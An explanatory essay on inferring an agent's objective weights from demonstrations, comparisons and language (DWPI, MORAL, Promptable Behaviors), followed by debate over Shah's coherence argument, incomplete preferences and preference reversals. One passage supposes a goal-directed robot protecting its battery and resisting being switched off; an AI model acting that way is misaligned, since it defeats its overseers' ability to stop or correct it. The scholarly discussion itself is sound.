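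When many weights lead to the same behavior, a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average in the training data. On the four-treasure map, every weight on value between 1/3 and 1/2 produces totals of 12 and −5, so the examples pair the same input with many different labels, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, about 0.42. The published estimates follow this pattern. In the treasure environment that Lu and colleagues used, the farthest treasure is best for every weight on value from 0.51 to 1, and the network's estimate was 0.75. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of weights in the training data. If the researchers had generated most of their examples with weights near 0.6, the same dive would have led to an estimate near 0.6.

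Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of the work, give a proof that a network can infer the weights from the totals. The proof relies on a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. But the mapping from totals to weights is not a function when a range of weights shares the same totals, so they count an estimate as correct if it leads to the same policy as the true weights.

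### Three environments

All the tests used small grid worlds. The treasure environment was a convex variant of Deep Sea Treasure, in which each of the ten treasures is the best choice for some linear weights, which isn't true of most treasures on the original map. In Traffic, an agent collects two items in the upper corners of a map and may cross roads with moving cars to reach them. Its five objectives are to take few steps, collect items, and avoid traffic violations, collisions with cars, and collisions with walls. In Item Gathering, the agent shares the map with another agent that pursues only red items. Its six objectives cover steps, walls, items of three colors, and the number of items the other agent collects. The weight on that last objective can be negative, in which case the agent does better when the other collects fewer items.

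The baselines were two versions of the matching search. The projection method, from Ikenaga and Arai, starts from a random weight vector and searches by trial and error, while the multiplicative-weights method uses the update rule above. In the 2023 preprint, DWPI's estimate fell in the correct range for all ten treasures, compared with eight for the projection method and nine for the multiplicative-weights method. The two baselines mostly missed where the ranges are narrow. One treasure is best only for weights from 0.10 to 0.11, and the projection method's estimate for it was 0.16, a small error that sends the submarine to a different treasure.

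Traffic is harder to judge, because nobody knows the ranges. The preprint directly compares the estimated weights with the true ones. The results below are for an agent meant to be "always safe" and come from demonstrations without deliberate errors.

| Objective | True weight | DWPI | Projection | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Items collected | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
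| Traffic violations | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with cars | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with walls | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

DWPI is clearly the best of the three. The projection method inferred a weight of zero on being hit by a car for the safe agent. The multiplicative-weights method put nearly all the weight on steps in all four Traffic scenarios, possibly because its update depends on the raw difference between totals, and step counts are much larger than counts of items or collisions.

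But the exchange rates implied by DWPI's estimated weights are less accurate than the weights appear to be. With the true weights, the agent would take nine extra steps to avoid one traffic violation, but with the estimated weights it would take one. This difference barely affects the squared error because both weights are small. An agent that used the estimate might behave like the original on the map it was trained on but still cross the road on a new map where the detour adds five steps.

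Averaged over the four Traffic scenarios, the squared error of DWPI's weights was 97.7% lower than the projection method's. In the preprint, the gap between the score obtained with the inferred weights and the score obtained with the true ones was also 60.6% smaller for DWPI. For the journal version, Lu and colleagues compared the totals that the weights produce in Traffic and Item Gathering instead of the weights themselves, because two nearly equal weight vectors can lie on opposite sides of a boundary and so produce different totals. DWPI's error in these totals was about 95% lower than the projection method's in Traffic and about 75% lower in Item Gathering.

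In the preprint, DWPI misjudged the cooperative agent in Item Gathering. It estimated a weight of 0.07 on red items, where the true weight was 0.30, and 0.28 each on green and yellow items, where the true weights were 0.15. These estimates were almost the same as those for the agents meant to be "fair" and "generous". One reason may be that the cooperative agent also had a weight of 0.30 on red items that the other agent collected. It then makes little difference to the score who picks up a red item, so an agent that leaves red items to its neighbor may look much like one that doesn't want them. The preprint also gave the agent a separate flag showing whether the weight on the neighbor's success was negative. The journal version dropped the flag, and Lu and colleagues report that DWPI then inferred the competitive agent's negative weight, which the projection method missed.

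DWPI also took less time than the baselines, even counting the training of both networks. In the preprint, it cut the time by 71% to 77% on the treasure map but only about 16% in Traffic. In the journal version, the reduction ranged from 50% against the multiplicative-weights method in Item Gathering to 95% against the projection method on the treasure map. The advantage should grow with the number of demonstrators, because only the baselines have to start over for each one.

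### Demonstrators that make mistakes

Matching totals works badly when the demonstrator is slightly incompetent. Suppose the submarine wastes one unit of time on its way to the treasure worth 12, so its totals are 12 and −6. A learner that dives efficiently for the 12 is one unit ahead on time, so the update rule lowers the weight on time each round until the learner goes for the 14 instead, then raises it again. The estimate hovers around 1/2, the upper edge of the correct range, so a demonstrator that wastes time looks like one that cares less about time.

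DWPI handles this by including mistakes in the training examples. For the preprint, Lu and colleagues added one or two unnecessary steps to 75% of them. The training data included totals of 12 and −6, labelled with the weights of an agent that wanted the 12. Given demonstrations with such mistakes, the network again got all ten treasures right, and the projection method got nine. The preprint reports 80% for the multiplicative-weights method, though three of the ten estimates it lists for that method lie outside their ranges.

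The journal version uses a more varied kind of mistake. In each state, the agent samples from its few best actions with probabilities that depend on their estimated values, so it sometimes takes the second- or third-best action. Half of all demonstrations came from this process, and DWPI still got every treasure right.

In both versions, however, the test demonstrators made the same kind of mistake as those in the training examples, so the network had in effect learned the correct model of their errors. The submarine with the slow clock makes a different kind of mistake, and DWPI would return the wrong weights for it without any sign of a problem. The network also returns an estimate for a demonstrator that takes the unsupported treasure worth 9, whereas the matching search would at least fail to settle.

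Randomness in the environment causes a milder problem. When cars move unpredictably, the same weights produce different totals from one episode to the next. Lu and colleagues therefore tried giving the network visit counts for each position instead of the totals. Over five random seeds, totals worked better on the treasure map and visit counts worked better in Traffic, where the cars' random movement changes an agent's totals more than its route. There was little difference in Item Gathering.

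### Asking questions

DWPI infers weights from demonstrations alone. An algorithm that can also query an expert may choose its queries to narrow the range of possible weights, as the analyst did when she offered the submarine new pairs of treasures. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this with a probability distribution over weights. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward function to the demonstrations of each of several experts. These learned rewards become the objectives, together with a hand-written reward for the main task if there is one. At first, all weight vectors within certain limits on sign and length are equally likely. The algorithm then repeats three steps: it trains an agent for a while on the average weights, has an expert choose the better of two runs by that agent, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, using the logit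 formula for the probability of each answer.

Suppose c, the submarine's penalty per unit of time, is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The submarine must choose between a treasure worth 12 that takes 5 units of time to reach and one worth 15 that takes 7. With β = 1, it would pick the nearer one 35% of the time if c is 1.2 and 65% of the time if c is 1.8. If it picks the nearer one, the probability that c is 1.8 rises from 50% to 65%. The most useful questions would rule out a large share of the weights whichever way the expert answers. MORAL searches for them among pairs of the agent's recent runs, since searching all possible runs would take too long.

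One test was a grid world with six people to rescue and a fire extinguisher to operate. The simulated expert always preferred the run in which more people were saved, and broke ties by time spent at the extinguisher. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons, without demonstrations or a hand-written reward, needed 1,000 questions to save 5.62 people, and its agent spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher.

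In the other test, an agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and the experts' demonstrations also avoided breaking vases. The simulated person who answered the questions had no weights and preferred whichever run came closer to a target ratio of the three tasks, such as 3:1:1. Such a person would rather see three packages, one person helped and one clean tile than six packages, one person helped and one clean tile, a preference that no positive weights can represent. MORAL still found weights that produced agents that mostly came close to the requested ratios. This is a good result for someone who wants an obedient agent, but the weights are misleading evidence about the person's preferences because they describe a utility function that the person doesn't have.

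The choice of objectives also limited what the answers could achieve. When Peschl and colleagues simulated a person who always preferred the run with more broken vases, the trained agent broke fewer vases over time, because both learned rewards penalized breaking them. As they point out, this protects against malicious instructions, but it also means that the agent can't learn a preference that the objectives rule out. The agents' deviation from the requested ratios rose sharply when one answer in ten was random, then more slowly as the share of random answers grew. Even with three random answers in ten, chosen questions did slightly better than questions picked at random and answered without error. Peschl and colleagues also found that agents trained anew on the learned rewards performed worse, which suggests that those rewards depend on the situations in which the algorithm learned them.

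### A demonstration, a comparison or a sentence

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, combine the two approaches for simulated robots that search houses for an object. Like Lu and colleagues, they train one policy that takes the weights as an input. Their five objectives are time, path length, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. They can estimate a user's weights in three ways.

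To use a demonstration, they look for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the user's actions, by minimizing

−Σ log π(a_t | s_t; w)

over w, where π(a_t | s_t; w) is the probability of the demonstrated action at time t. This requires no further reinforcement learning, because the policy stays fixed and only five numbers change. To use comparisons, they ask which of two runs, or two groups of runs, the user prefers, and fit weights with the logit formula. To use language, they give ChatGPT a description of the objectives and the user's instruction and ask it for the weights.

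Here people provided the demonstrations and answers. Because nobody knows a person's true weights, Hwang and colleagues compared the estimates with weights they had asked human experts to design for each of five scenarios. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction.

| Source of the estimate | Amount of data | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
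| Demonstration | 1 run | 0.707 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 50 answers | 0.358 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 500 answers | 0.897 |
| Comparisons of groups of two runs | 25 answers | 0.935 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 1 instruction | 0.614 |

Some of these similarities are less impressive than they look, because an uninformative estimate can also score well. If an expert puts half the weight on one objective and splits the rest evenly, an estimate that puts equal weight on all five already has a similarity of 0.8. The scenarios' weights may have been more lopsided, but this baseline would still be above zero. Hwang and colleagues also asked people whether runs generated for a scenario suited it better than runs generated for another. People chose the matching runs 65% of the time when the weights came from group comparisons, 60% when they came from ChatGPT, and 55.6% when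 they came from a single demonstration. Guessing would give 50%. The estimates from demonstrations also spread the weight more evenly over the objectives. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because several similar weight vectors can produce the same run. Their procedure also averages the results from several starting points, which would flatten the estimate further.

### When nobody has listed the objectives

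The methods so far start from a list of objectives or, in MORAL, from demonstrations sorted by expert. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask what an analyst can learn from comparisons alone if she knows only how many objectives there are. They let the expert give one of four answers about two runs: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared because each is better in some respect. The last answer reveals conflicts between objectives, which a forced choice hides. The expert also doesn't need an exchange rate between them.

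Let δ be the list of differences between the two runs, one number per objective. In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: a constant α
- can't compare: γ times the spread of δ, plus a constant β

The spread is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations of the differences from their average, and γ sets how strongly conflict leads to the fourth answer. The probabilities of the expert's answers therefore depend on δ only through its sum and spread. With two objectives, the sum and spread determine the two differences except for their order, but with three objectives they don't. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both have a sum of 0 and a spread of about 2.45, so the expert's answers have the same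 probabilities in both cases.

Drago and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains no matter how much data there is. With two objectives, a sufficiently varied set of comparisons identifies both rewards but not which is which. With three or more, the learned objectives can be continuously rotated into each other without changing the probability of any answer. Both results assume a fixed γ. An analyst who assumes the wrong γ will also misjudge how much the objectives conflict. The sum of the objectives is identifiable in every case.

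They illustrate the result on a five-by-five grid with a simulated expert who follows their model. The possible objectives are reaching a target cell, staying near the top row, and keeping away from obstacles. Each of ten runs used 5,000 comparisons and the expert's true γ. With two objectives, the estimates closely resembled the true rewards after correcting for a constant shift and a possible swap of labels. The constant shift is harmless because every trajectory has the same length. With three objectives, part of the penalty for being near obstacles appeared in the other two estimated rewards, and the reward for the top row included a bonus at the target cell.

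This matters when interpreting weights on learned objectives. In the worst case, giving all the weight to the first learned objective amounts to true weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. If the first true objective is to keep away from obstacles, the agent will be rewarded for approaching them. Drago and colleagues show that this can't happen as long as the weights on the learned objectives are fairly equal. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 produce a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, but this guarantee no longer holds once one weight reaches 2/3 and the other two are equal. With two objectives, it always holds. They know of no way to identify many objectives from four kinds of answer, and they conjecture that there is a limit.

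### Demonstrators with weights by construction

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a trained agent with one fixed weight vector, generated by the same process as the training examples, so some linear weights were certain to fit. They also tested it in the environments where the network had trained, so the results cannot show whether the estimates would predict choices on a new map. Drago and colleagues' expert likewise answered according to the model they were fitting. Hwang and colleagues used people, but their method assumes that a user's preferences are linear and don't change. Lu and colleagues list nonlinear utility functions and real human demonstrations as future work.

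A demonstrator whose tradeoffs change with the situation would be a much harder test. Suppose a submarine dives for the 8 when a storm is coming and for the 14 when the sea is calm. The first choice implies that c is between 2 and 3.5, and the second that it is below 1. If storms threaten half the time, the submarine's average totals are 11 for value and −5 for time, almost the same as if it always dived for the 12. A network that has learned to allow for slightly imperfect demonstrations would probably return a weight on value near 0.42, which means a c of about 1.4. The submarine doesn't have that exchange rate in either storms or calm water. Looking at the dives one at a time would show the difference, because none of them went to the 12.

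## Shah's construction: why any behavior maximizes some utility function

A submarine that dives for the 8 in a storm and for the 14 in calm water may still maximize a single utility function, if that function takes the weather into account. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took this idea further in 2018 while criticizing the coherence argument, which holds that capable agents should come to maximize expected utility and would then be dangerous if their goals were even slightly wrong. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Shah objected that every agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function, including agents that pursue nothing at all.

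### One point for every move

Take any policy, and let a history h be everything the agent has observed and done so far. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy earns a point at every step, which is the maximum possible, so the policy maximizes U no matter what the policy is. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. After each history, U gives a point to the robot's next twitch and nothing to any other movement. If the robot twitches at random, U can give a point to every movement it might make, so they all tie for best. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same construction to describe an agent that is rewarded for whatever it does.

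The formula needs a fix if a run can end. Suppose a submarine's policy is to take the shortest route to a treasure five moves away, which earns 5 points. If it first moves one square in the wrong direction, it earns nothing for that move, but the treasure is now six moves away, so following the policy from there earns 6. A commentator on Shah's argument, who had helped publish the construction earlier, fixed this by giving no more points once the submarine has departed from the policy. The submarine then earns 0 if it goes wrong on its first move and 4 if it goes wrong on its fifth, both less than the 5 it earns by following the policy.

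The twitching robot and a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible both maximize expected utility, but only the second is dangerous, because it might protect its battery and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The twitching robot does neither, and if it breaks down, we can choose a U that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment.

### What the theorem rules out

Shah's construction may seem to refute the theorem that economists use to justify expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes. Its preferences have to satisfy four conditions:

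- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

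By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

On a fixed set of outcomes, this is a strict requirement. The ten treasures on the original map form 45 pairs, so an agent that strictly prefers one treasure in each pair can have any of 2^45 patterns of preference, about 35 trillion. Only 3.6 million of these, roughly one in ten million, are free of cycles. Gambles add further restrictions. If the agent is indifferent between the treasure worth 8 and a gamble with a 60% chance of the 14 and a 40% chance of the 1, then on a scale where the 14 has utility 1 and the 1 has utility 0, the 8 has utility 0.6. That utility constrains the agent's preferences over every other gamble that involves the 8.

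Shah's U avoids all this because its outcomes are whole histories. A history never comes up twice, so no later choice can contradict an earlier one. The theorem remains true, but it rules out no behavior. Tests of whether someone's spending stays consistent as prices change do restrict behavior, because they treat a basket of goods as the same basket at any price.

### The same behavior under two descriptions

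An analyst could describe the storm submarine as an agent whose tradeoff weight changes with the weather. With an exchange rate c of 2.5 in storms, the treasure worth 8 scores 0.5, and all the others score below zero. With a c of 0.5 in calm water, the treasure worth 14 scores highest. Or she could give it one fixed scalar:

value − 0.5·time − 2·(time spent in a storm)

This function produces the same dives on every map and in all weather, so the submarine's behavior cannot show which description is right.

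If the weights may depend on the whole history, the analyst can find weights that explain almost any behavior. Suppose the delivery robot drives slowly one day and fast the next. With w1 fixed at 1, a w2 of 4 explains the first day and a w2 of 0.5 explains the second. The only exceptions are choices that no positive weights favor, such as medium speed with hard braking. Even that choice becomes optimal with weights of −0.5 on hours saved and −1 on parcels kept whole, which reward losing time and breaking parcels.

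So asking whether an agent acts on one scalar utility or on weights that change with context is meaningless until we specify which differences between outcomes may count. Time in a storm and time in calm water are plausibly different goods. The robot gave up two hours for a parcel on Monday but only ten minutes on Tuesday, after the wording of the order changed. That difference is harder to justify, but a utility function that treats parcels from the two orders as different goods would still fit the robot's behavior perfectly.

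### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome examined this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), long before Shah. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) recounts his example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, though he has a sensible reason for each of them. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice.

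Redescribing outcomes can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović describes Herb, who cares only about the return on his investments but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent. Any cycle can be removed in the same way, so transitivity rules out no preferences. Shah's construction goes further by including the entire past in the outcome.

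Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may draw his distinction. But this solution requires somebody to judge which preferences are reasonable, whereas many decision theorists wanted rationality to require only consistency.

Filipović thinks this judgment soon becomes difficult. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains over home because he would feel silly spending the day at home watching a documentary about mountains. If that feeling justifies a distinction, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about car companies don't. Filipović would rather describe the outcomes coarsely and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

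James Dreier proposed asking the agent instead. If Maurice would prefer "home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, a choice he could never face in practice, then the alternative matters to him and his cycle is reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, responds with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing and prefers the city to the mountains, but in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Asking about every such comparison would fix this but would take many more questions. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a description of the options as given and can't determine whether that description is legitimate.

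An analyst of trained agents has an easier task than Broome because she only needs to predict choices, not decide whether they are rational. She can list the differences that count before she looks at the data, then check whether one set of weights fits. If none does, she can add a difference and test the new function on choices she hasn't used. The term for time in a storm passes such a test, since its two numbers predict the submarine's dives on maps it has never seen. Dividing Herb's Fiat shares into two kinds, however, doesn't predict what he would do if someone offered him Toyota shares.

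### Prediction, resources and training

Fernandez makes a similar point about goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez grants that the twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but asks whether that fact helps anyone predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the ones that score a point would be much longer and no more accurate. Most people predict a chess program's next move better, however, by asking what they would do to win than by working through its code. On this view, a system seems goal-directed to an observer when the observer's best way of predicting it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility.

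Shah replied that this definition covers too much to support an argument that AI is dangerous. Many people without technical training understand a laptop best as something that pursues goals, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The reply matters less for estimating tradeoffs, where the analyst claims only that a function with a few parameters predicts many choices and can check this by measuring its accuracy on held-out choices.

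Other commentators want to restrict what a utility function may depend on, for example to states of the world, meaning snapshots at a single moment. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started with $150 less, which no utility function over places and money can explain if more money is better. A utility function over histories could explain it, since the agent might enjoy the tour. But allowing only snapshots also excludes some ordinary aims. If an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next millennium, there may be no snapshot that shows whether she succeeded.

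Another proposal is to start from a system's resources. Even a bacterium has to use a limited food supply efficiently, so we may be able to learn something substantial about how it swims from a theorem about waste. Shah accepted this for particular systems, whose resources are often obvious, but he objected to arguments that try to deduce a system's behavior solely from the fact that it is intelligent.

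The proposal most relevant to trained agents treats two histories as the same outcome if nothing that shapes agents would distinguish them. Nobody rewards a robot for one random sequence of twitches over another, so a utility function that favors the first sequence is not allowed. Defenders of the coherence argument have also replied to Shah that reinforcement learning penalizes agents that go round in circles, and so would remove any preference for doing so. These are reasonable expectations about training, but they don't follow from a theorem, which was Shah's point. Relying on them also requires knowing which differences affected the agent's training. If training on human ratings can unintentionally reward length, as the data of Chen and colleagues suggested, it can also make an agent value the wording of an order.

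### Pressure from inside

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's construction shows only that observed behavior can't prove an agent incoherent. The agent's internal preferences may still conflict, which would make it incoherent. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the people in it settle their argument.

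Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant could have wanted exactly this sequence. If instead it wants a good membership and to save money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent assistant might replace it.

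Grace expects such pressure to favor some preferences over others. For example, an agent might not care whether it buys a red ball when the price is anywhere between 10 and 15 blue balls. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to develop a taste for one elaborate sequence of purchases. If she is right, exchange rates should become steadier as agents improve, and Shah's strange utility functions should be rare among trained agents even though nothing rules them out. This prediction can be tested, and Mazeika and colleagues have counted preference cycles in language models.

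She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, and an agent with nothing like preferences inside it might be under no pressure. An agent's tradeoffs can also vary without being incoherent. For example, it could value a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days with no internal conflict. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, which gives the owner a reason to retrain it.

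### Options that an agent leaves unranked

Both Shah and his critics mostly took for granted one of the four conditions, completeness, which says that an agent ranks every pair of outcomes. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves as saying it is "very dubious" whether the assumption is appropriate. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) reports that Robert Aumann, who developed a version of utility theory without completeness, thought it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

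Completeness is a substantive assumption about an agent's preferences. An agent that has to choose may pick arbitrarily, so one choice doesn't show whether it was indifferent between the options or had no ranking at all. This is a problem for the common defense of completeness, mentioned in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), that people make choices in the end. The sweetening test separates the two cases by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, she will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If she can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't decide it for her.

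Suppose an agent has two objectives and prefers one option to another only when the weights (0.7, 0.3) and the weights (0.3, 0.7) both favor it. Offer it these options:

| Option | Amounts of the two objectives | Score with (0.7, 0.3) | Score with (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| A+ | (3.2, 1.1) | 2.57 | 1.73 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1.60 | 2.40 |

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ scores higher under both sets of weights. It has no preference between B and either A or A+, because B scores higher under one set of weights and lower under the other. A utility function would therefore have to satisfy U(A+) > U(A), U(B) = U(A) and U(B) = U(A+). These can't all be true, so no single utility function over these options reproduces the agent's preferences. But adding the same amount to both of A's objectives raises both scores by that amount, so the agent prefers the improved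 A to B once the addition exceeds 0.8.

A fitted utility model might not reveal the missing preferences. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. It then takes A+ over A every time and splits its choices evenly in the other two comparisons. The logit formula can't fit this, because the even splits imply that all three utilities are equal, yet the agent always takes A+ over A. But the Thurstonian model can come close by treating B as an option of very uncertain value. The analyst can expose the problem by sweetening B as well, to (1.1, 3.2). The agent always takes the sweetened B over the plain one, while still splitting its choices evenly between either of them and A or A+. No means and spreads in the Thurstonian model reproduce all of these results.

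An agent that picks one of the two sets of weights at random before every choice does reproduce these choices, so this is another case where two descriptions fit the same choices. An agent with two sets of weights also behaves oddly with gambles. Suppose it can choose C = (1.9, 1.9), which scores 1.9 under both sets. It prefers a coin toss between A and B to C, because the toss scores 2.0 on average under both sets, yet it prefers neither A nor B to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, independence conflicts with the plausible rule that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

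### Whether unranked options cost anything

The usual argument that agents will not have such gaps is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Let A− = (2.8, 0.9), which is worse than A under both sets of weights. The agent can take A, or give it up for a choice between B and A−. It has no preference between A and B, so it may give up A. It also has no preference between B and A−, so it may then take A−. If it tosses a coin both times, it ends up with A− a quarter of the time when it could have had A. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) developed this argument in detail and, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), then used completeness in his arguments for the other three conditions.

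The philosopher Elliott Thornley claimed in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments, which show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Under the complete class theorem, a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility, but the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

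Money pumps make further assumptions, and Thornley rejected one of them. An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down". After giving up A, it refuses A− and takes B. The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if it can see which offers are coming. Suppose it gave up A, the remaining options are B and C, and B is worse than A. Under the rule, it must take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B, but then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A for two worse options. A simpler rule, swapping only for something the agent prefers, also defeats this pump but makes the agent miss opportunities. If it could swap A for B and then B for A+, it would refuse the first swap and keep A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a choice rule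 by Petersen (2023) that formalizes the idea and makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

Some critics thought Thornley was only disputing a word. Shah offered a small theorem that if an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Shah noted that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

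Others thought completeness was reasonable to expect and challenged Thornley to describe a capable, economically useful system without it. One answer is that ranking every option takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that coherent maximization of expected utility is intractable, and that an agent that hastily fills gaps in its preferences may create cycles, which are easier to exploit than gaps.

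Gustafsson objected that the rule is unreasonable. When the agent chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available, and B is not better than A−, so the agent has no reason to refuse A−. Thornley replied that he was predicting what advanced agents might do, whether or not they had a reason in Gustafsson's sense. That seems a fair reply for trained agents, because training that penalizes the loss could equally well produce complete preferences or the rule. For example, Grace's buyer of red balls might pay 15 blue balls for one and later sell it for 10. It could avoid the loss by settling on a price of 12, or by refusing to sell for less than it paid.

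Another worry is that an agent following the rule ends up acting as if its preferences were complete, since after turning down A it treats B as better than A−. Thornley answered that this happens only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take very long or never happen. Until then, its choice between B and A− depends on what it turned down earlier. An observer could describe this behavior as a preference gap combined with a rule, or as maximizing a single utility function over outcomes that include the agent's past refusals. The sweetening test can reveal a gap only if the analyst has already decided that A− is the same outcome whether or not the agent once turned down A.

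## Gamblers who reversed their preferences: tradeoffs made up during the choice

An analyst can learn how an agent values two gambles by letting it choose between them or by asking it to price each one. An agent with one utility function will put the higher price on the gamble it chooses. But people often put the higher price on the gamble they rejected. This matters for inferring weights because the methods described so far assume that a tradeoff exists before anyone asks about it.

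The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people chose between gambles mostly by the chance of winning, but priced gambles mostly by the amounts of money involved. They therefore looked for pairs of gambles on which these two habits would conflict. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
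|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

The long shot's expected value, or average payment over many plays, is (11/36)·16 − (25/36)·1.50. The two bets have almost equal expected values, so a person's choice between them shows how much chance of winning they will give up for a larger prize.

### The experiments of 1971

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked participants to choose the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs, and later to price each bet on its own. In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of these students, 127 asked for more money for the long shot every time they had chosen the likely bet.

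In the second experiment, participants named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest price they would accept for it. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made every choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third time. The table gives the share of choices that contradicted the prices.

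| Experiment | After choosing the likely bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary sales | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary purchases | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers can't explain these reversals. Suppose each person ranks two bets the same way in both tasks but sometimes answers wrongly by accident. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the equations for this model and found that no split of true preferences between the bets fit any of the three experiments. The closest possible value was an even split, and accidents would then produce both kinds of reversal equally often. But in the first experiment, participants chose the likely bet and priced the long shot higher on 42.5% of pairs, and did the opposite on 3.1%.

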